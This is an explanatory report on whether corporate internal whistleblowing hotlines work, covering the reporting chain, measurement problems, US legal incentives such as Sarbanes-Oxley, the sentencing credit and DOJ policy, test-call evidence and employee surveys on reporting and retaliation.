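# Do Internal Whistleblowing Hotlines Work? The Corporate Evidence and What It Predicts for AI Labs

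## What an internal hotline does and how its success could be measured

An internal hotline is a formal channel through which staff can report suspected wrongdoing inside their organisation to someone other than their boss, often anonymously. It can be a phone line, a web form or an email address. Companies, public agencies and charities run hotlines, many because a law requires it. Staff use them to report problems such as stolen money, harassment, unsafe work and falsified records. Frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, now rely on such channels for part of their safety commitments.

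Hotlines are hard to evaluate because people mean different things when they say that a hotline "works", and because the best evidence would be a count of unreported wrongdoing, which is difficult to obtain.

### From the first message to the board

Suppose a technician at a medical device company sees that a supervisor has changed test results so that a faulty batch passes. Employees would usually take a problem to their supervisor, but that would not help here, so the technician calls the number on a poster in the canteen. The person who answers, who may work for an outside vendor, takes down the account and sends it to the company. The technician could also have filled in a web form or sent an email. U4's *Responses to common challenges encountered when establishing internal whistleblowing mechanisms* also lists physical letter boxes and face-to-face meetings. Some concerns arrive indirectly,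 when a line manager hears of a problem and passes it on. Nowers and Terracol (2025), in *Monitoring Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, a guide for the anti-corruption group Transparency International, count these transfers as reports too. A report is therefore any concern that enters the organisation's case system, whatever route it took.

The technician also has to decide how much to reveal about their identity. ISO's international guideline, *Whistleblowing management systems* (2021), distinguishes three types of reporting. In open reporting, the reporter gives a name and doesn't ask for secrecy. In confidential reporting, the recipient knows the name but shares it only with those who need it. In anonymous reporting, the recipient never learns the name, though some web platforms still let an investigator and the reporter exchange messages.

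A case manager at the company reads the report and triages it, which in ISO's terms means sorting it by type and urgency, taking any immediate precautions and assigning it to someone. A complaint about the shift rota goes to the personnel department. A report of altered safety tests goes to an investigator, who pulls the records, interviews people and decides whether the allegation is true. The substantiation rate is the share of closed reports that investigators find wholly or partly true. Managers then have to act on those reports, for example by disciplining the supervisor, recalling the batch or changing who signs off tests. A board committee receives periodic summaries, and the technician should be told what happened. Nowers and Terracol consider that feedback essential, since they say people keep quiet mainly because they believe nothing will come of reporting.

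Hotline systems often don't cover complaints of retaliation, meaning harm done to someone for reporting. Nowers and Terracol note that many organisations handle those complaints through a separate grievance procedure. The hotline's records can therefore list a case as closed even though the person who reported it has since lost their job.

### The reporting chain

For the faulty batch to come off the market, several things have to go right in order. Someone must notice the problem, report it, and get the report to a person with the skill and independence to deal with it. An investigator must then confirm it, and managers must fix it. This is the reporting chain, and the chance that a given piece of wrongdoing gets all the way through is a product:

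P(noticed and fixed) = P(noticed) × P(reported, if noticed) × P(reaches a competent recipient, if reported) × P(confirmed, if it reaches one) × P(fixed, if confirmed)

Each factor after the first is the probability of that step given that all the earlier steps succeeded. The table follows 100 cases of real wrongdoing through two companies. All the numbers are invented. The companies differ only in that company B's case manager sends most reports to the head of the department under suspicion.

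| Link | Company A: probability | Company A: cases remaining | Company B: probability | Company B: cases remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed | 0.8 | 80 | 0.8 | 80 |
| Reported | 0.6 | 48 | 0.6 | 48 |
| Reaches a competent recipient | 0.9 | 43.2 | 0.1 | 4.8 |
| Confirmed | 0.7 | 30.2 | 0.7 | 3.4 |
| Fixed | 0.8 | 24.2 | 0.8 | 2.7 |

Company A fixes only about 24 cases in 100, even though none of its links looks bad, and Company B fixes about three. If B made every other link perfect, it would still fix only ten, because the product of the links cannot exceed the weakest one. If both companies ran a publicity campaign that raised the chance of reporting from 0.6 to 0.9, A would fix about 12 more cases in 100, while B would fix one or two more.

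Both companies received 48 reports, so a board that looks only at the number of reports cannot tell them apart. The substantiation rates do differ, at 63% and 7%, but B's directors might easily read their figure as a sign that the staff complain about nothing. (Real hotlines also receive mistaken and malicious reports, which the table leaves out. A fair investigation has to clear people as well as catch them.)

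The formula can also mislead anyone who treats its links as independent. Ercole (2026), in *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure*, models British hospitals as a repeated game between a whistleblower, the management and a group of colleagues. A colleague who backs up a report invites scrutiny of their own conduct, so colleagues may withhold support from a report they privately believe. In the model, protecting the reporter's job can bring in more reports without changing the rate at which management validates them. That would still produce more confirmed cases, but it would not improve the validation rate, which was the failing link. This is theory, not a measurement of hospitals, though investigators who depend on witnesses will recognise the mechanism.

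Later steps in the chain can also affect earlier ones. When confirmed problems go unfixed, staff find out, and the next person who notices something has less reason to report it.

### Five things "works" can mean

ISO defines effectiveness as the extent to which an organisation carries out its planned activities and achieves its planned results. That is reasonable for a management standard, but it leaves open whose plan counts. At least five results are in play:

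- **Detection:** the company learns of wrongdoing that it would otherwise have missed, or learns of it sooner.
- **Deterrence:** people behave better because a colleague might report them.
- **Lower legal costs:** the company pays less in fines, settlements and lawsuits.
- **Protection of reporters:** those who speak up keep their jobs, their prospects and their peace of mind.
- **Prevention of harm to outsiders:** customers, patients, neighbours or the public escape an injury.

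Nowers and Terracol rightly list avoiding damage to the organisation and avoiding damage to the public interest as separate objectives, because a company can protect itself while harming the public. Suppose the device maker confirms the technician's report, dismisses the supervisor, pays the technician a settlement and says nothing to the hospitals that bought the batch. The hotline detected the fraud and may well have saved the company a lawsuit, at least for a while, but the patients are no safer than before.

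Detection and protection can also conflict. If only three people saw the altered results, an investigator who asks for them nearly identifies the technician as the reporter. *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (2026) studies this problem for an outside auditor who decides which organisations to inspect. Keeping the reporter's name secret is not enough, because the organisation can see that an audit followed and infer that someone reported it. The proposed remedy is to choose some audits at random, so that no organisation can be sure a report triggered its audit. However, random audits leave an auditor with a fixed staff less time to inspect organisations that someone has reported.

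Deterrence also makes the number of reports hard to interpret. A hotline that deterred all wrongdoing would receive no reports, but so would one that employees were too afraid to use.

Official tests of compliance programmes separate design from results. According to Utah State University's *US DOJ Evaluation "Hallmarks Summary"*, the US Justice Department asks whether a programme is well designed, whether the company applies it in good faith, and whether it works in practice. JD Supra reports that the department's 2020 guidance, since updated, also had prosecutors ask whether anyone had used the hotline. An unused hotline is a reason for suspicion, but use comes in the middle of the chain and is a poor measure of any of the five results.

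### Why a low count proves little

Organisations usually state report volume as the number of reports per 100 employees per year. Mondaq's *The signals of a healthy speak up culture* points out that a high volume can mean trust or risk, and a low volume can mean stability or silence. The number of true reports equals the number of incidents, times the chance that someone notices an incident, times the chance that they report it (the first two links of the chain). A company sees only the number of reports, so it can't tell how much wrongdoing there was or what share of it staff noticed and reported. In another invented example, twelve reports could come from 20 incidents in a company where staff notice and report 60% of them, or from 400 incidents where they notice and report 3%.

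The number of reports also depends on how an organisation records them. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026), from a large vendor of hotline software, finds that organisations which log concerns from every source have more than twice the median report volume of those which log only phone and web reports. Much of that gap may come from record-keeping rather than from how people behave. NAVEX also warns that few reports of retaliation do not necessarily mean that the risk of retaliation is low.

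An experiment in Bangladesh gives some idea of how much harassment a low count of reports can miss. For *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2023), Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues surveyed 2,245 workers by phone at two plants of a large clothing manufacturer. Of those asked directly, 1.5% said their supervisor had physically harassed them, 1.8% reported sexual harassment and 9.9% reported threats. Other workers, chosen at random, were surveyed using a method the researchers call hard garbling. As J-PAL's *A Safer Monitoring Tool to Help Workers Report Harassment in Bangladesh* explains, the interviewer told these workers that the survey would automatically record one in five answers as "yes". A supervisor who obtained the data therefore couldn't be certain that a particular worker had complained.

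The researchers can subtract the automatic answers afterwards without knowing which individual answers were real. If one answer in five is an automatic "yes" and a share p of workers intend to say "yes", the recorded share of "yes" answers is 0.2 + 0.8p. A recorded share of 24.6% would therefore put p at about 5.7%.

With that protection, reports of physical harassment rose by 290%, of sexual harassment by 271% and of threats by 45%, so the most serious conduct had been the most underreported. Friendly conversation before the questions and leaving out the worker's team and supervisor made no significant difference by themselves. This is consistent with the argument about audits, because workers seem to have wanted a way to deny having complained, and a promise of discretion was a weak substitute.

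The experiment tested a phone survey at one manufacturer. A hotline relies on workers to come forward unprompted, which is harder. The garbled figures also measure what workers chose to report rather than what supervisors did, and garbling makes false complaints safer as well as honest ones. Even so, because workers were assigned at random, the rise is due to the survey method rather than to some difference between the groups. Boudreau and colleagues infer that reporting may be most suppressed where harassment is worst. If so, a ranking that treats fewer complaints as better could put some of the worst companies near the top.

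In the same data, only 8% of teams with at least one worker who reported sexual harassment had a second worker who did. An employer that waits for two complainants before acting, to avoid weighing one person's word against another's, would miss most cases.

### The missing comparison

Even if a company knew exactly how much wrongdoing it had, it could not tell what its hotline had contributed, because nobody can observe the same company in the same year without the hotline. Researchers have to compare the company with something else, usually other companies, and the comparison can go wrong in two common ways.

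Selection bias arises when the cases studied are not representative of all cases. NAVEX includes only organisations that received at least ten reports in the year. This excludes many small firms that get few reports simply because they have few employees, but it also excludes any larger firm with a paper hotline, one that exists in policy documents but that staff distrust or cannot find. Studies of famous whistleblowers have a similar gap, because it is hard to write a case study about someone who successfully stayed anonymous. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that only 13% of its whistleblowers had sought anonymity, and attributes this partly to sampling bias.

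Confounding occurs when a third factor produces a link between two things. Children in homes with a piano may get better marks at school, but giving every household a piano would probably do little for marks, because parents with money and time tend to buy pianos and also help with homework. Similarly, attentive managers may run a hotline that staff trust and also prevent lawsuits in many other ways. Companies with well-used hotlines would then face fewer lawsuits even if the hotlines contributed nothing. Statistical adjustment helps only with differences that somebody has measured, and most datasets don't measure managers' honesty.

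The Bangladesh study avoided confounding by assigning the survey methods at random. When researchers cannot do that, an outside shock sometimes serves the same purpose. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) used the collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen after the Enron scandal of 2001. About a fifth of large listed American companies had been Andersen clients, and all of them suddenly faced new auditors and a suspicious press, regardless of their own conduct. The study looked only at misconduct that had begun before the collapse, so the extra scrutiny could expose it but could not have deterred it.

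The share of firms committing fraud equals the share that commit it and get caught, divided by the chance that a fraud gets caught. Only the share that get caught can be observed. But if Andersen's former clients had been no more likely to commit fraud than other firms, any extra fraud exposed among them must be due to the closer scrutiny they received. Suppose fraud is exposed at one in 100 ordinary firms and at three in 100 of the former clients. Ordinary detection then catches at most a third of fraud, and less if the closer scrutiny also missed some.

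The actual estimate was close to that, at 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45. This implies that two in three frauds go undetected in normal times, and that about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year. "Fraud" here means alleged misconduct, most of which never reached a verdict. The estimate also assumes that Andersen's clients were typical of other companies beforehand, which earlier accounting research supports. It covers detection by anyone, including auditors, journalists, short-sellers and the company's own staff, so it doesn't show how much hotlines contribute.

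## Why companies have hotlines, and how many exist only on paper

American law gives companies several reasons to have a hotline. Stock exchanges will not list a company unless its board has arranged to take complaints about the accounts. Judges can cut the fine of a convicted organisation that had an effective compliance programme, which must include a reporting channel. Prosecutors consider the same programme when they decide whether to charge the company. The European Union makes internal channels compulsory for most employers with 50 or more workers, and California now requires them of the largest AI developers. Whether these rules also give companies a reason to run a good channel depends on how well judges and prosecutors can tell good channels from bad ones.

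### Complaints about the accounts

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 301 makes the audit committee, the directors who oversee a company's accounts and its outside auditor, responsible for handling complaints. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the American stock markets, put the section into effect through Rule 10A-3. The SEC's *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees* explains that the rule bars exchanges from listing the shares of a company that does not comply. The committee's members must also be independent, so an employee who suspects the finance director can reach people who don't work for that director.

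Mondaq's *SEC Adopts Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees* sets out two procedures that an audit committee must establish. One is for receiving, keeping and handling complaints about accounting, internal accounting controls or auditing. The other lets employees raise concerns about questionable accounting or auditing confidentially and anonymously.

The rule does not require a phone line, a web form or an outside vendor. It sets no deadline for a reply and no standard for an investigation, and it gives the reporter no right to hear the outcome. The SEC left these choices to each committee because listed companies differ. A company could arguably comply by providing a postal address and passing the letters to the committee once a quarter.

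Rule 10A-3 also covers a narrow range of subjects. The technician who saw altered safety tests has no accounting complaint unless the company also booked sales of a batch it knew it would have to take back. Many companies run one hotline for every kind of concern, so the technician would probably find a number to call, but the rule would not require the audit committee to act on the call.

Even an accounting complaint can stall after it reaches the audit committee. The University of New Hampshire's *Anonymous Whistle-Blowing Systems Are Often Dysfunctional, New Research Finds* (2010) describes an experiment with 83 highly experienced audit committee members. Each read an allegation that executives had committed financial reporting fraud, judged its credibility, and decided how much to spend on investigating it. The researchers concluded that committee members can fail to investigate anonymous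 allegations sufficiently. strategy+business suggests that this may be because anonymous reports can lack detail and nobody can question the source, or because a thorough investigation might uncover an error so large that committee members lose their own seats. The decisions were hypothetical, and directors facing a possible lawsuit might take more care, but section 301 makes people like these participants responsible for handling such complaints.

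strategy+business also cites a study from the National Bureau of Economic Research in which the share of frauds detected by whistleblowing fell from 21% to 16% after the Act. That is an awkward result for supporters of section 301, though a weak one. Such studies can count only frauds that became public. If a hotline helped a company to stop a fraud early and quietly, the case would drop out of the figures.

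Section 806 of the Act protects employees of listed companies from retaliation when they report what they reasonably believe to be fraud against shareholders, certain other frauds or a breach of SEC rules. A report to a supervisor or an internal investigator is enough. Someone who loses a job over such a report must first complain to the Labor Department, and can win reinstatement and back pay. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added a stronger remedy, which lets whistleblowers sue directly in court and win double back pay. But in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court limited that remedy to people who have reported to the SEC. Paul Somers, a vice-president at a property company, had complained only to senior managers before the company dismissed him.

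An employee who tries the internal hotline first must therefore rely on the weaker statute. An article in the National Law Review criticizes the Justice Department for encouraging employees to report internally when many of them have no legal protection if they do. The criticism is overstated for fraud at listed companies, where section 806 applies. It is fairer for someone like the technician, who has a safety concern and would need protection from another law.

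### A discount on the fine

The sentencing guidelines for organisations cover much more than accounting. They took effect in 1991 and apply to companies, charities, unions and local governments that federal courts convict of serious crimes. Section 8B2.1 of the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing of Organizations* (November 2025) defines an effective compliance and ethics programme, which needs written standards, board oversight, training, auditing, discipline, a proper response to any crime it detects, and a reporting system. The organisation must have, and publicise, a way for employees and agents to report possible crimes or ask for guidance "without fear of retaliation". The system may allow for anonymity or confidentiality, but unlike Rule 10A-3, the guidelines do not require it.

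A programme can count as effective even though it missed the crime in question. Without that allowance few convicted organisations could hope to qualify.

The judge works out the fine in stages. The base fine is the largest of three amounts: a figure from a table that reflects the seriousness of the offence, the organisation's gain from it, and the loss that the organisation caused at least recklessly. The judge then calculates a culpability score, which starts at five points and rises or falls with the facts of the case. Section 8C2.5(f) takes off three points for an effective programme. Each score has a minimum and a maximum multiplier, and the base fine times each of them gives the range:

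Fine range = base fine × minimum multiplier, up to base fine × maximum multiplier

The credit lowers the multipliers from 1.00 and 2.00, at a score of five, to 0.40 and 0.80, at a score of two. On a base fine of $10 million, this cuts the range by 60%, from $10–20 million to $4–8 million. The table shows how the credit combines with other adjustments.

| Other facts that change the score | Score without credit | Fine range without credit | Score with credit | Fine range with credit |
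|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | $10m–$20m | 2 | $4m–$8m |
| Company cooperated and accepted responsibility (−2) | 3 | $6m–$12m | 0 | $0.5m–$2m |
| Company also reported the crime itself, in good time (−5 in all) | 0 | $0.5m–$2m | −3 | $0.5m–$2m |
| Company has 5,000 or more employees and an executive took part (+5) | 10 | $20m–$40m | Normally unavailable | Normally unavailable |

These multipliers are still current. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026) raised the table of base fines from 1 November 2026, so $10 million now corresponds to offence level 27 instead of 28. The Commission's summary, *Inflationary Adjustment* (2026), does not list the multipliers among the revised tables.

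The credit lowers the fine range by the largest proportion for a company that cooperates but did not report itself. It doesn't change the range in the third row, because the multipliers stop falling at a score of zero, though a judge may consider a negative score when choosing a fine within that range. A company that plans to report its own crimes therefore gains little from the credit, but it may need a hotline to learn of those crimes.

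A company also loses the credit if it unreasonably delays reporting an offence to the authorities after learning of it. It may take reasonable time to investigate first, and it need not report if it reasonably concludes that nobody committed an offence. It normally loses the credit, too, if a director, a senior executive or a head of compliance took part in the offence, condoned it or deliberately ignored it. If a lower-level manager with substantial authority, such as a plant manager, did so, the court presumes that the programme was not effective unless the company proves otherwise.

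There is an exception to the rule on senior involvement, and it bears directly on hotlines. The company can keep the credit if:

- the people who run the programme can report directly to the board or one of its committees;
- the programme caught the offence before outsiders did, or were likely to;
- the company promptly told the authorities; and
- nobody who runs the programme was involved.

This rewards a channel that can carry bad news past the chief executive, which is where an ordinary chain of command is least use.

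The fine rules don't cover environmental offences or most food and drug offences, so they might not apply to the technician's employer unless the court treated the altered tests as fraud.

### Why so few companies have earned the credit

*The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (Grilli, Maass and Ray, 2022), a thirty-year review by US Sentencing Commission staff, covers 4,946 organisations that federal courts sentenced between fiscal years 1992 and 2021. Eleven received credit for an effective compliance programme. The fine rules applied to only about half of the organisations, so the fairer figure is 11 out of 2,421, or 0.5%. None of the eleven had reported its own offence, and six had fewer than 50 employees.

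Later figures are similar. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Culpability Factors for Sentenced Organizations* shows that one of 36 organisations received the credit in fiscal year 2025. Again, none of the 36 had reported itself.

One explanation is that organisations with good programmes rarely end up in court. Grilli and colleagues found that 89.6% of sentenced organisations had no compliance programme, and they suggest that the lack of one may contribute to prosecution. But 70.4% of the sentenced organisations had fewer than 50 employees, and a small firm is unlikely to have a formal programme whether or not it breaks the law. Nobody can say how much the programmes helped without knowing how many similar firms stayed out of court and how many of those had programmes.

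A less flattering explanation is that courts saw many programmes and thought little of them. The review records 398 organisations with some kind of programme and eleven that received credit for one. Some of the 398 fell outside the fine rules, and others must have lost the credit because of delay or senior involvement. Courts found that managers had taken part in or tolerated the crime in 58.3% of the cases where the fine rules applied, and the share was two in three in the 2025 figures. A hotline might have been most useful in these cases, but they are also where the law makes credit hardest to get.

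Grilli and colleagues think it fair to infer from the low number that the authorities use other remedies against organisations with effective programmes. If so, the sentencing records suffer from selection bias, because they contain mainly companies with weaker programmes. The eleven cases show that almost no company gains from the credit at sentencing, but we can learn little from them about how much a hotline helps a company before that stage.

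### What prosecutors look for

A convicted company can lose customers, licences and government contracts, as well as having to pay a fine. Prosecutors can decline to charge a company, or agree to hold off if it reforms. In 1999 the Justice Department told prosecutors to weigh a company's compliance programme when making that choice, and the SEC adopted a similar approach to its own cases in 2001.

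The U.S. Department of Justice sets out its current criteria in *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024). Forensic Risk Alliance, a consultancy, reported in 2026 that the September 2024 version was still guiding assessments. Prosecutors consider how effective a programme was both at the time of the offence and when they make their decision, so a company with a hotline that didn't work can still gain something by repairing it after the crime comes to light. Their assessment can affect the type of settlement, the size of any penalty, and whether the company must accept continuing obligations such as an outside monitor. The sentencing credit, by contrast, depends on the programme in place when the crime occurred.

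The Justice Department's criteria for reporting channels are more demanding than Rule 10A-3. Gust and Fratto's *Confidential Reporting of Misconduct Is Key Under DOJ Guidance* highlights the department's view that a trusted and efficient way to report is a hallmark of a well-designed programme. Prosecutors are to ask whether employees know about the hotline and feel comfortable using it, and whether the company ever tracks a report from start to finish. The 2024 version added questions about training on retaliation and about practices that discourage reporting. A prosecutor who asked all these questions seriously would learn a good deal about most stages of the reporting process.

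On 10 March 2026 the Justice Department issued its first policy on corporate crime for the whole department. According to Debevoise's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026), companies that report their own misconduct may avoid charges or pay much smaller penalties. The policy builds on a May 2025 version that covered only the Criminal Division, and replaces the separate policies of other parts of the department.

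Some companies cooperate fully and fix the problem but don't meet all the policy's terms, perhaps because they came forward too late. A&O Shearman's *US DOJ Releases New Uniform Corporate Enforcement Policy* says these companies still get an agreement not to prosecute, no monitor, and 50–75% off the penalty, unless the case is especially bad. This reduction is about as large as the 60% sentencing discount, and it comes without a conviction. Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* says the department still expects companies to have effective compliance programmes.

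The new policy also gives companies a deadline for acting on internal reports. If an employee takes the same allegation to both the company and the Justice Department, which now pays awards for some tips, the company can still get credit for coming forward. To qualify, it must report to the department as soon as reasonably practicable and within 120 days of receiving the employee's internal report, according to Ethena's *Quarterly Compliance Round-up* (2026). A company that leaves a hotline message unread for four months could therefore lose its chance of leniency. This is a much stronger incentive than the sentencing guidelines provide, since under those a company that neglects its hotline only misses a discount that almost nobody gets.

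How often a hotline has changed a charging decision is unknown. The department uses no fixed formula, and the Sentencing Commission does not collect data on whom prosecutors choose to charge. A good programme probably helps a company most at the charging stage, which is also the stage with the least public evidence.

### A test of the hotlines themselves

Judges and prosecutors usually examine a hotline after something has gone wrong. Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School tested hotlines in the ordinary course of business for *Paper Versus Practice* (2020), published in the *Journal of Accounting Research*. He invented four cases of alleged misconduct, two of them financial, and reported them to nearly 250 companies through the companies' own channels. He recorded whether a person could get through, and whether and how fast the company responded. *The Difficulty of Being Good*, an earlier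 version of the paper, sets out the design.

About one company in five had an obstacle to reporting. Examples in ProMarket's summary of the working paper include a disconnected phone line, an email that bounced, and a direction to the wrong website. Anyone at the company could have found these basic faults by trying to make a report. When a report got through, most companies responded in good time.

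One in five of nearly 250 companies is about 50. If the sample were random, the true share among similar companies would probably be between 15% and 25%, allowing only for sampling error. The journal received the paper in December 2017, so the tests predate the department's more recent guidance, and the share may have changed since.

The method is very useful because it doesn't depend on what companies or employees say about their hotlines. Surveys of compliance officers would hardly have found the disconnected phones, because an officer who knew a line was dead would presumably have fixed it. Unlike vendors' data, an invented case can also reveal a channel that nobody has managed to use.

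The figure may overstate how many hotlines exist only on paper, because an employee who reaches a dead phone line might find that the web form works. It may also understate the number, because a company can answer promptly and then do nothing. Soltes could see whether a company replied, but his cases were invented, so he couldn't see whether it would confirm or fix real wrongdoing. The test also couldn't measure whether the company's own staff trusted the hotline enough to call it.

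Even if every faulty channel lost every report, the chance that a report gets through would fall by only about a fifth on average. Company B, in the earlier example, lost nine in ten of its reports by sending them to the wrong person. Misdirecting reports can therefore do far more damage than a dead phone line, which is shameful but cheap to repair. A test call that gets a polite reply would not reveal that reports are going to the wrong person.

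### The charge of cosmetic compliance

The legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec made the best-known case against rewarding companies for such programmes in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003). Courts and regulators want companies to make a real effort to prevent wrongdoing, but they can't easily observe effort from outside, so they look for visible signs of it, such as a code of conduct, a training course or a hotline. A company can produce all of these without changing how it does business. If judges and prosecutors cannot tell a sham programme from a genuine one, the company gets lower penalties and a better reputation at little cost. The penalties then deter less, and companies spend money on programmes that prevent nothing. Krawiec argued that there was little evidence that internal compliance structures reduced misconduct, and some evidence that they did not.

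Suppose, using invented numbers, that a real programme costs $1 million a year more than a cosmetic one, and that the company estimates a 2% chance each year of being sentenced with a base fine of $10 million. In the simplest case above, the credit would save it $6–12 million if it were sentenced, which averages $120,000–240,000 a year. So even if judges could spot every cosmetic programme, the credit alone would not pay for a real one. The company would need other benefits worth at least $760,000 a year, such as a better chance of avoiding charges or the value of catching wrongdoing. If judges could not tell the difference, a cosmetic programme would earn the same discount for $1 million a year less.

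Krawiec also pointed out that the people who sell and staff compliance programmes gain when the law rewards those programmes. The compliance business has grown. Grilli and colleagues cite a newspaper count of more than 500 companies with ethics officers in 1998, up from 200 six years earlier, and report that Citigroup alone had 26,000 compliance staff in 2015. They regard the wide adoption of the guidelines' criteria as the guidelines' greatest achievement. Krawiec would not count adoption as an achievement unless misconduct also fell, which the review does not measure.

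The field test supports a narrower version of the charge. About a fifth of the companies had a channel with a fault that the most basic check would have exposed, which is hard to reconcile with a serious effort. But most of the others answered, which would be unnecessary if their channels were only for show. The eleven credits in thirty years also weaken part of Krawiec's argument, since they suggest that companies have seldom won a lighter sentence with a cosmetic programme. Companies may still have won leniency from prosecutors this way, but prosecutors' reasons are mostly private.

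Another reply to Krawiec is that even a hotline set up for bad reasons lets employees put in writing things that managers would rather not have on record. Rule 10A-3 requires audit committees to have procedures for receiving and retaining complaints. A dated complaint can show a prosecutor when the company knew of a problem and help a dismissed employee prove that the report came before the dismissal.

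An anonymous tip to the hotline of Chemours, a chemicals company, led to an internal review of how executives had timed payments to meet cash-flow targets that helped determine their bonuses. *An Important and Enduring SOX Legacy* (2025), from The D&O Diary, a blog on directors' legal liability, reports that the chief executive and chief financial officer left, and that investigations by the SEC and the Justice Department and a shareholder lawsuit followed. The company said its review had found no material misstatement of its accounts.

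Directors have a personal reason to take such records seriously. Under a line of cases that began in Delaware with *Caremark* (1996), shareholders can sue directors who make no good-faith effort to set up a reporting system. Grilli and colleagues cite a later decision holding that directors can also breach their duty by intentionally or recklessly ignoring warning signs of fraud. A hotline therefore helps directors show that they tried to set up a reporting system, but the reports it receives can become evidence that they ignored warnings. A board that sets up a hotline only for show takes on that risk.

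This answers Krawiec only in part, because a hotline creates no record if it is disconnected or staff are afraid to call it. The company also holds the file and can have its lawyers run the investigation, and courts will often shield the lawyers' communications from outsiders. The record is most useful where a regulator, a court or a shareholder has the power to demand it and some reason to suspect that it exists.

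## How many employees see wrongdoing, report it and suffer for it

A hotline works only if employees who see wrongdoing report it. A company can't count those who stay silent from its own records, so most of the evidence about them comes from surveys.

The Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *ECI Announces Publication of the Global Business Ethics Survey U.S. Trends Report* (2025) gives the results of a long-running American survey. More than 2,800 employees of for-profit companies answered it in 2023, and 46% of them had observed misconduct. 64% of those who observed misconduct had reported it, and 49% of those who reported it perceived retaliation.

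At these rates, 46 out of 100 employees saw misconduct. Of those, 29 reported it and 17 did not. About 14 of the 29 felt that someone had punished them for reporting. The 49% is a share of those who reported, so reading it as a share of all employees overstates retaliation more than threefold.

"Reported" also has a looser meaning in these surveys than in hotline records. Respondents usually mean that they told someone at work, most often a manager, and many of those conversations are never logged in a case system.

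### Why the surveys disagree

Other surveys report very different rates. Kemp, in *Most Unethical Behavior Goes Unreported and Unresolved*, describes a nationally representative Gallup survey of 21,543 American employees in May 2024, in which 23% had first-hand knowledge of unethical behaviour and 43% of those had reported it. HR Acuity's *Workplace Harassment Hits Near Seven-Year High* (2026), based on a January 2026 survey of 2,043 American employees, gives corresponding figures of 55% and 78% for 2025. In Ethisphere's *2025 Ethics & Compliance Report* (2025), which draws on 1.2 million responses from staff at 98 companies worldwide, about half of witnesses said they did not report what they saw.

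The last two columns of the table come from multiplying the published percentages.

| Survey | Employees who saw misconduct | Observers who reported it | Reported, per 100 employees | Stayed silent, per 100 employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics & Compliance Initiative, 2023 | 46% | 64% | 29 | 17 |
| Gallup, from Kemp, 2024 | 23% | 43% | 10 | 13 |
| HR Acuity, 2025 | 55% | 78% | 43 | 12 |

The samples are too large for chance to explain much of the difference, but the wording of the questions probably explains a good deal of it. Gallup asked about unethical behaviour by colleagues or a manager. HR Acuity counted people who had experienced misconduct as well as those who had witnessed it, and victims of bullying have a personal reason to report it, which bystanders lack. HR Acuity also defined misconduct broadly. According to HR Dive, the most common types were favouritism or nepotism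 (37%), bullying or intimidation (36%) and breaches of policy or the code of conduct (27%). Many people who would call favouritism misconduct might not think of it when asked about unethical behaviour.

Survey answers also depend on memory. Gallup asked about the past year, and HR Acuity asked in January about the calendar year that had just ended. People forget small incidents and mistakenly include memorable ones from outside the period, so two surveys that ask about the same period can count different events.

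The samples differ as well. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative left out government and charity employees. Ethisphere's respondents work for companies that let an outside firm measure their ethical culture, and such companies are probably better run than most. Their staff may also be less frank in a survey that comes through their employer.

None of this fully explains why the share of employees exposed to misconduct in HR Acuity's own surveys rose from 41% to 55% in a single year. American workplaces are unlikely to have changed that much so quickly. A change in who answered, or in how they understood the questions, seems at least as likely.

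The three surveys agree much more closely on how many employees saw something and kept quiet (12 to 17 in 100) than on how many reported something (10 to 43 in 100). HR Acuity found 32 more observers per 100 employees than Gallup did, and 33 more reporters. We would expect this if a broader question mainly picks up grievances that people already raise with their manager, but with only three surveys it could also be a coincidence. Still, it is safer to say that about one employee in seven saw something last year and told nobody than to cite any of the published reporting rates.

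All these organisations have a commercial interest in the subject. HR Acuity makes software for managing employee complaints, Ethisphere sells compliance services, and Gallup advises companies on management. Deloitte, which sells compliance advice, sponsored the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's report. Alarming numbers help to sell such products and services, although HR Acuity also reported that 90% of employees whose cases had been resolved thought the outcome fair. The commercial interest doesn't make the survey answers false, but it is a reason to look closely at definitions and headlines.

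Comparing one survey's results over time avoids some of these problems, provided the questions and sampling stay the same. In the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's survey, 75% of employees who saw misconduct reported it in 2017, compared with 71% in 2020 and 64% in 2023. This decline is better evidence that employees have become less willing to report misconduct than a comparison between different surveys would be.

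### Futility and fear

When Gallup asked people why they had not reported wrongdoing, 22% said they thought nothing would be done, 20% feared retaliation, and 9% had reported something before and had a bad experience. HR Acuity found that a much higher share, 46%, feared retaliation. Ethisphere also cites worry about damaging relationships at work.

EY's *Global Integrity Report 2024* gives the fullest breakdown of why people withhold concerns. EY, an accounting and consulting firm that also sells compliance services, surveyed 5,464 people around the world. Those who had withheld a concern in the previous two years could give more than one reason.

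| Reason for not reporting | All who withheld a concern | Board members | Employees below management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought nobody would act on it | 38% | 38% | 46% |
| Worried about their career | 35% | 30% | 37% |
| Feared for their personal safety | 30% | 35% | 28% |
| Felt pressure from management | 27% | 32% | 25% |
| Thought it was not their responsibility | 26% | 27% | 26% |
| Loyalty to colleagues | 25% | 26% | 24% |
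| Loyalty to the organisation | 22% | 30% | 13% |
| Did not know whom to tell | 20% | 23% | 20% |

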